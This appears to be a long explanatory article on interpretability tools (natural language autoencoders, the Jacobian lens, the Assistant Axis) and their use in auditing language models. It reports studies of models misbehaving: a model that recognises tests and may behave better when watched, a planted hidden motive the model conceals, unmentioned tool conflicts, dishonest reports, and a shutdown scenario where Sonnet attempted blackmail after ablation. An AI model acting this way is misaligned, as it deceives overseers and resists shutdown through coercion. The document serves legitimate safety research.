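An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model, the one under study. One of them, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Its prompt contains a request for four or five snippets describing a vector, along with a placeholder token. The program replaces the placeholder's starting vector with the activation, rescaled to a fixed length. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time. It never receives the text the target model was processing.

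The reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. It uses only the target model's layers up to the one that produced the original activation. It takes the explanation as input inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation on the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Untrained copies of the target model fail at this. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. Claude wrote the descriptions from the text alone, so at this stage the verbalizer learns to imitate Claude's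 guesses. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The verbalizer writes several explanations z of the same activation h, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate AR(z). The reward for an explanation is

reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that score above the others in their group. At the same time, ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to reconstruct h more accurately from the same explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the style it learned from Claude. In early runs without the imitation stage, the explanations sometimes became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

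### Scoring a reconstruction

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the FVU that Google DeepMind reports for its SAEs:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Anthropic first rescales all activations to length 1. Suppose a test set contains only two activations, (0.6, 0.8, 0) from a line about a rabbit and (0.6, −0.8, 0) from a line about a mouse. Their mean is (0.6, 0, 0), so always guessing the mean gives a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64.

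| Activation | Explanation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | "A rhyme about a rabbit, from a 1921 children's book" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 |
| (0.6, −0.8, 0) | "A poem about a mouse" | (0, −1, 0) | 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40 |

The NLA's average error is 0.24, so its FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.64 = 0.625. In Anthropic's experiments, imitation alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

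### Why a good score doesn't make the text true

Suppose the rabbit line doesn't come from a book. If the reconstructor has learned to ignore dates and sources, it returns (0.8, 0.6, 0) whether or not the text mentions a "1921 children's book". The error stays at 0.08, so training creates no pressure to remove the false detail. A false detail could even raise the score if the two models came to use it as a code for something else. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can still describe the activation wrongly.

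Tests on released NLAs suggest this happens in practice. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims in explanations by the NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B with false alternatives, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but only 1.6% to 4.2% of the claims made the reconstruction worse when changed, depending on the threshold. Paraphrasing did little harm, while masking the content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the general topic. Dingeto calls the result a lower bound because the test often misses information that the activation contains.

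Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to choose between competing explanations of an activation. It picked the right explanation over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the right explanation with one claim made false, it picked correctly only 60.2% of the time, 1.5 standard errors above chance. Denamganaï treated the NLA's own explanations as true, but some of them probably contained errors too, which would make the choice harder.

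Private codes don't seem to be the main cause in the larger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï got a similar result with rewritten explanations. Dingeto, however, found codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks. The risk is therefore real, but those tasks were much simpler than ordinary text.

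### How often the explanations are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation, meaning false statements in the explanations, by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims about each document and checked them against it. About 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of those naming an entity, such as a person, and 24% of those giving a specific detail. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

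Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to show whether an individual claim was true. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. These measurements cover only claims about the input text. Claims about what the model believes or plans cannot be checked against that text, and their error rate could be quite different.

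The exact wording of an explanation deserves little weight. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), Gemma 3 12B processed 60 medical cases, each under two prompts that were identical up to a certain token. The two activations at that token differed only by rounding noise, and the verbalizer always chose its most likely next word, yet the two explanations were identical in only 17 of the 60 cases. In the others, the wording differed but the meaning agreed.

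Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, while writing quality declined. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, in tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, unsupported details increased with training. Neither result suggests that more of the same training will remove the errors.

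### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to check Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed the drink to champagne, the model still replied in Russian. They also counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five transcripts, in which the model switched to a different language each time. The language of the reply appeared in the explanations well before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

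This made them suspect that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the paper's most convincing case, because the evidence in the data doesn't depend on the NLA being right.

In another case, a user asked Opus to work out a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

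In the audit, the researchers also looked for evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a model might behave better in a test than in real use. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the response, and a language model judged whether any of them referred to a test. The judge agreed with two human graders on 97% of 186 explanations.

By this measure, Anthropic found awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where Opus never mentioned it, and on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Of 16 evaluations, 10 had rates above 5%, and in 7 of those the model never voiced suspicion.

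These percentages depend on counting a transcript as aware if the judge flags even one of its 50 explanations. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are rare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

The measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in each. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal signal for artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way, so these results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

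A low reading is also hard to interpret. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA explanations showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning did. One reason is that the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the explanations for tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

### Changing a model by editing its explanation

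Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the reconstructor to check explanations by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that token. When the added difference was strong enough, the model ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though this worked only about half the time.

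A second experiment is more informative, because adding a mouse direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely. Opus had a system prompt stating that even numbers earn a reward, and it gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference made odd answers more common, even though the edit did not mention any new number. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

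### Finding a planted motive

For the auditing benchmark, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

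An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned the model and could use various tools. It succeeded if its report showed that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had an SAE. NLAs also raised its success rate when it could search all the training data. They didn't help when the agent could search only the pretraining documents, because it found the Oxford paper almost immediately.

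The improvement is large, but the agent still failed in more than five runs out of six, and the conditions were favourable. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. A real auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it too had learned about the Oxford paper and may have added information that the activation didn't contain.

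### What outsiders received

Anthropic published training code and four trained pairs of models, each for one layer about two-thirds of the way through the target model. *NLA Models*, a collection on first author Kit Fraser-Taliente's Hugging Face account (kitft), lists the eight models as separate downloads. None of the pairs is for Claude, whose weights are closed.

| Model | Layer | Hosted on Neuronpedia |
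|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | No |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | Yes |

The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives an FVE of 0.752 for the Qwen pair. The training data was half chat and half web text, and the Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use.

Anyone who wants to read another layer has to train a new pair. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript could require generating five million tokens.

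On Neuronpedia, visitors can chat with either hosted model and select tokens to explain, or start from a prepared example such as the rhyming couplet. Lin and Chanin limit the API to 120 requests an hour by default, each for up to 16 tokens. At that rate, explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript takes more than five hours. Researchers can ask for a higher limit by email.

### New pairs and new uses

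Others soon trained their own NLAs. Andy Xu made one for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts but could not reproduce the planning in the poetry example. According to the model card, *Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct NLA L18*, it also failed to show multi-step reasoning. In a question about the country containing Dallas, the explanation for "Dallas" identified a city but not the United States, and the one for "country" mentioned Japan and Tokyo. ceselder trained an NLA for a larger model, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, and its FVE rose from 53% at the start of reinforcement learning to about 78% after 800 steps.

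An NLA can sometimes work on models other than its target model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs explained nearly as much variance in lightly fine-tuned versions of their target models as in the originals. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated activations from other models into the format used by the NLA pair for Qwen 2.5 7B. A classifier trained on explanations of Qwen's activations identified behaviours from explanations of the translated activations with 85% to 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for Qwen itself.

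Lin and Chanin tried using an NLA to label SAE latents. They gave Gemma's verbalizer a latent's direction instead of an activation, and its output sometimes matched the latent's automatic label and the examples that most strongly activated the latent. They stress that the experiment was unscientific and that they don't know why it works.

They also tried three ways of scoring existing labels. In the first, the reconstructor turned the label into an activation, which they compared with the latent's direction. The scores were almost always very low, and Lin and Chanin suspect a conceptual error. One possible reason is that the reconstructor has learned to turn several paragraphs into a whole activation, while a label is a few words about a single direction. In the other two, the verbalizer described the latent, and they compared the meaning of its description with the label. These methods worked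 tolerably, and slightly better when they used only the description's last paragraph, which in these NLAs describes the token.

### Do the explanations reveal reasoning?

Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested three of the released pairs on competition mathematics. The models had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to happen internally, and the verbalizer read the last token before the answer. Gemma 3 27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. The explanation mentioned the answer in 84% of these cases but singled it out in only 42%, and only 16% of the explanations resembled a chain of reasoning. Llama's results were similar, and Qwen's were much worse. Hu and Greenblatt conclude that NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal such reasoning.

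Some of what looks like reasoning in an NLA's explanations may be guesswork. When Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent explanations from the problem text alone, the best of ten allowed as good a reconstruction of the activation as the NLA's own explanation. They also tested versions of one problem that differed only in a number. For all three models, the average activation across the versions was closer to the original activations than the NLA's reconstructions were. The FVE measured against that average is therefore below zero, so a high FVE on varied text doesn't mean that an NLA captures small differences.

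In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether NLAs help explain ordinary model behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

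In some runs, Opus could also call an NLA up to five times, for up to 32 tokens each time. It predicted no better with the NLA than with the transcript alone, and SAEs didn't help either. The explanations usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had an explanation that explicitly stated the cause.

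### Changing the recipe

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a task where NLAs do help. Qwen3 8B had to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. The much stronger Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone than Qwen did, so the advantage may shrink when the auditor is more capable than the model under study.

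The improved NLA reads 28 layers at once, along with a summary of earlier tokens. A short final stage of training uses a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Applying the same reward throughout training had made the explanations vague and hedged.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make explanations less informative. All their scores improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for identifying a book's period or a plausible method for a mathematics problem.

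*Understanding Confabulation* changes the reward. Suppose one explanation narrows an activation down to (0.6, 0.8, 0) or (0.6, −0.8, 0), and another narrows it down to (0.6, 0, 0.8) or (0.6, 0, −0.8), with both options equally likely in each case. The best single guess for both explanations is (0.6, 0, 0), with an expected error of 0.64, so the standard reward can't favour the correct one. The paper's Flow-NLA models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, so training can distinguish the two. In the paper's tests, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness from standard training while limiting the growth of false details and writing defects.

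## The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They used it to argue that Claude has a counterpart to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought in people. The J-lens needs only one matrix per layer, calculated from the model itself, whereas a natural language autoencoder requires training two language models and reads a single layer. The J-lens outputs only a ranked list of single tokens.

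### Decoding a middle layer

The J-lens improves on an older technique, the logit lens. The logit lens takes the activation h from a middle layer and applies W_U, the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into token scores, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The shortcut works fairly well near the end of a model, where few layers remain to change the stream. Earlier in the model, a concept may be represented in a different direction from the one W_U associates with the matching word. In one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". Both lenses showed "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers. In the layers before those, the J-lens showed "color", while the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

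To correct for this, the J-lens estimates what the remaining layers do. If someone slightly changes h at layer ℓ on token t, the last layer's stream changes on that token and on later ones. For very small changes, the effect is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry says how much one number in the last layer moves per unit of change in one number at layer ℓ. The Jacobian differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over many texts and over all pairs of a token t and the same or a later token t′:

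J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The average leaves out whatever is peculiar to one text and keeps what the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later.

Suppose activations have two numbers, and W_U scores "ant" by the first and "spider" by the second. A middle-layer activation is (2, 1), so the logit lens gives "ant". In one text the Jacobian has rows (0.4, 1) and (1, 0.2), and in another it has rows (−0.4, 1) and (1, −0.2). Their average has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the later layers typically swap the two numbers. Multiplying (2, 1) by this matrix gives (1, 2), so the J-lens gives "spider".

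### Fitting a lens

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For each text, the program runs one backward pass for each number in a residual stream activation, and each pass covers all layers. A model the size of Gemma 3 27B, with 5,376 numbers per activation, would need about 5.4 million passes. On Sonnet 4.5, ten texts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other lenses. Using ten texts would reduce the total for the Gemma-sized model to about 54,000 passes.

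The finished lens is also small. For the same Gemma model, each layer's matrix would have about 29 million numbers. All 62 layers together would have about 1.8 billion, fewer than a single wide SAE from Gemma Scope 2.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic published his review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Nanda's group fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, using only four texts. The lens seemed to work, though they did not check it thoroughly.

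Another alternative, the tuned lens, also uses a linear map for each layer, but the map is trained to match the model's final output, so the lens shows the answer early. On the Mars prompt, it showed "red" from about a third of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on six sets of prompts whose intermediate step was known but unstated. The J-lens found the intermediate step most reliably on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which they consider an advantage because they want to see the steps before the answer.

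Nanda notes that much of the J-lens's measured gain over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Versions restricted to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests.

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could name or whether the lens fails there. In the last few layers, the lens only shows the next token. The interesting output comes from the layers in between.

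### The workspace claim

According to global workspace theory, the brain is a collection of specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many of these processes can read from. People can then report it, deliberately hold it in mind and reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in what they call the J-space. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction at a given layer that raises that token's score. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so a mix of enough of them can reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore count only sparse mixes. An activation's J-space component is its closest match using up to about 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights. This component never explains more than 10% of the variance in activations, after subtracting what the same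 number of random directions would explain.

To test what the J-space does, they swap concepts. If the matrix V has two J-lens vectors as its columns, then

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector in the activation. The swap exchanges the two amounts and doesn't change anything perpendicular to both vectors. In the two-number example, "spider" has the vector (1, 0) and "ant" has (0, 1), so the swap turns (2, 1) into (1, 2), and the J-lens now gives "ant".

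When Sonnet had silently picked a sport and was about to name it, "soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. Swapping the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction made Sonnet name rugby. This result is partly built in, because the method looks for directions that make the model say particular words. Reasoning is a harder test. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet normally answers "8". Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to "6", though neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such questions, swaps gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

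Swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the number, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. If the "spider" vector just contained a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same layers.

Other directions might work as well as the J-lens vectors. To check, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations, and split it into its J-space component and the rest. They then repeated the swaps with each part:

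| | Naming an item from a category | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-space component's share of the variance | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success with plain J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success with the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the rest | 5% | 28% |

Success means that the new item reached the model's top five candidates in the naming task, or that the new answer came first in the questions. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect also seems to pass through the J-space. This is the paper's best evidence that the J-space matters more than its size would suggest.

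### Holding a thought and reusing it

Claude can also hold a concept in the J-space while doing something else. When Sonnet was asked to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the J-space, followed by "seven" in later layers. The evidence that Claude controls this deliberately is weaker, because merely mentioning a concept put it in the J-space on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, though calling the concept irrelevant reduced its presence.

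A workspace should also let different processes use the same information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a single swap, "France" for "China", that changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But in the full results, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers.

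The failures mostly involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens to begin with. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in directions that don't match the number tokens. Either way, the evidence for a shared format is much stronger for countries than for concepts in general.

### What Claude does without the J-space

The theory predicts that practised, automatic processing bypasses the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's workspace. Sonnet then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

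Line lengths gave an even clearer contrast. When Sonnet continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, and numbers appeared there. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change the line breaks.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, across a range of layers, but kept those for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Sonnet could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in its activations.

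Anthropic's claim that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space is too broad. With the J-space disrupted, scores on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering choices, fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

The use of the word "automatic" is also somewhat circular. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks need the J-space, and they suggest that automatic processing in a model could be defined as processing that does not need it. Under that definition, automatic tasks would not need the J-space whatever the experiments found.

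### What the commentators accepted

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in their commentary. They say it meets one of their two criteria for machine consciousness, that information be globally available, but they see only preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring. The result supports their own theory, but they also pressed the Anthropic team about gaps in the work, and the team ran new experiments in response.

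One gap concerned ignition, in which a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends either to enter the brain's workspace fully or to fade. Gurnee and colleagues imitated such a stimulus by giving Claude a blend of two country names as a single token. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-lens starts to give readable output, the activation switched sharply to one country or the other in its J-space component. The rest of the activation also shifted toward one country or the other, but somewhat later and less sharply.

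Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot, since estimates for human working memory are usually three or four. When the new tests used lists of unrelated words, only about six remained in the J-lens at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared after Claude had read only the first few. The 25 vectors therefore often express one idea, such as "animals", in many words. The commentators accept that capacity is limited but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

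A second commentary comes from Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, and Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities. Butlin and colleagues separate three claims of increasing strength:

- Some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a single, unified stream.
- The stream works like the workspace in the theory, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting to all of them.

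They find strong evidence for the first claim and inconclusive evidence for the second. On the third, Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they have not shown separate modules.

The evidence for broadcasting is hard to interpret because the J-lens selects directions that strongly influence later output. One would expect such directions to have wide effects even if each worked through its own separate mechanism. MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. An experiment on attention heads gives better evidence of a shared mechanism. Switching off the 1% of heads that best relay J-space content cut the rate at which Claude reported an artificially injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. However, Butlin and colleagues point out that these heads may relay only parts of the J-space.

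None of this settles whether Claude has experiences. Butlin and colleagues raise their estimate modestly but remain very uncertain. With the J-space ablated, Claude described its own experience in flat, mechanical language, but it described other people's experiences the same way. The ablation therefore seems to affect writing style at least as much as anything about Claude itself.

Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate steps and that the J-lens gives useful access to it, but takes no firm position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace. Nanda also considered whether "Paris" might just be "France" plus a direction for capital cities, in which case Claude would not need to reason in steps. The comparison between swapping intermediates and swapping answers persuaded Nanda that this was not the explanation in Claude.

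### Looking for hidden motives

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to audit models. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Sonnet had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers ablated the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13.

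This suggests that Sonnet behaved well partly because it recognised a test. However, the ablation also made it harder for Sonnet to write such words. The share of runs in which it called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda considers the result confounded because the change could come from what Sonnet wrote as well as from what it silently recognised.

The lens also detected a planted motive in a model trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, as in the NLA auditing benchmark. Even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens. Neither word appeared for a normal version of the model, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained one. Nanda was impressed, but warned that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, which would make planted motives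 easier to find than natural ones.

Nanda reports that when an automated auditor used these tools, the J-lens did moderately better than SAEs and matched NLAs in some settings. It did much worse on language switching and on reward hacking, where a model games its scoring. Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting explanations that auditors then check by other means.

The researchers also tried to change what appears in the J-space. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. In later tests without the request to reflect, its score for dishonest reports about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" brought the score back to 0.22, while the same ablation left the untrained model at 0.25. The training seems to have worked largely through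 those directions, at least on this test. On a second test of deception, ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

### Concepts longer than one token

A J-lens vector exists only for single tokens, so at one point in the blackmail scenario the lens showed "black" and a reader had to guess the rest. One of two extensions that Gurnee and colleagues tried is the template lens. Claude wrote passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, and the researchers derived a direction for each word from the activations just before it. This lens showed "blackmail" in full. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" direction for the "Beethoven" one also changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the final answer.

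The oracle lens uses a model trained to generate short phrases whose directions together reconstruct an activation. In the same scenario, its phrases included "expose his affair and". Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it produces fewer false details than an NLA, because its reconstructor is fixed before the final training and cannot adapt to them. But the oracle lens reconstructs much less of the activation, and it requires training two extra models, so it loses the J-lens's main advantage.

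### Results on open models

As with NLAs, independent checks have to use open models. The ready-made lenses on Neuronpedia make this easy to try. Its example repeats the spider question on a Qwen model, and "spiders" ranks first in the J-lens. On smaller models, swaps easily overshoot and work better over fewer layers, according to Neuronpedia. It invites others to contribute lenses, especially for larger models and other model families.

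Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, ran a more systematic replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted their lens on 25 texts and had to write new test questions suited to the model.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Present, but less clean than in Claude |
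| Multilingual prompts and typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda describes the core claims as replicated, which seems fair for reading concepts out of a model. The support for silent reasoning is weaker, because the two-step questions and arithmetic are among the paper's main evidence for it. Nanda suspects that the factual questions were too easy because the model directly relates pairs such as France and Paris, and that the other failures may reflect mistakes or a weaker model.

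Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large models and don't know whether small ones have a comparable workspace. A model that cannot answer two-step questions without writing out its reasoning has no intermediate step for the lens to detect, so a failed replication on a model as small as GPT-2 would be weak evidence about Claude.

Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase. In a new finding from the Qwen work, the J-lens showed several that mean roughly "what does this mean?" on ambiguous text such as puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. In an example the researchers selected, Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but steering against these tokens made it praise the nutritional value of eggs instead. Ablating the tokens had little effect. Nanda stresses that the results are preliminary, but suspects that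 models trained mostly on English have similar representations, which the J-lens would miss because no single English token expresses them.

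## Releases on personas, attention heads and sparse models

The Assistant Axis has one direction per layer, which tracks how close a chat model is to its usual character as a helpful assistant, whereas the Jacobian lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Developers train this character into a model that has already learned to continue all kinds of text, and the model can still play many other characters.

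### The Assistant Axis

To find the axis, Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost". For each role they wrote five system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which makes 1,200 answers per role. After a judge model had filtered out answers that didn't play the role, the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself, and subtracted:

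axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation in other roles

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without using the assistant's answers. In each model, this direction had roles such as analyst and reviewer at one end and roles such as bard and ghost at the other. It was close to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. The axis therefore seems to reflect a real division among the model's characters, though a different list of roles might have given a different main direction.

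Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When asked its name while acting as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

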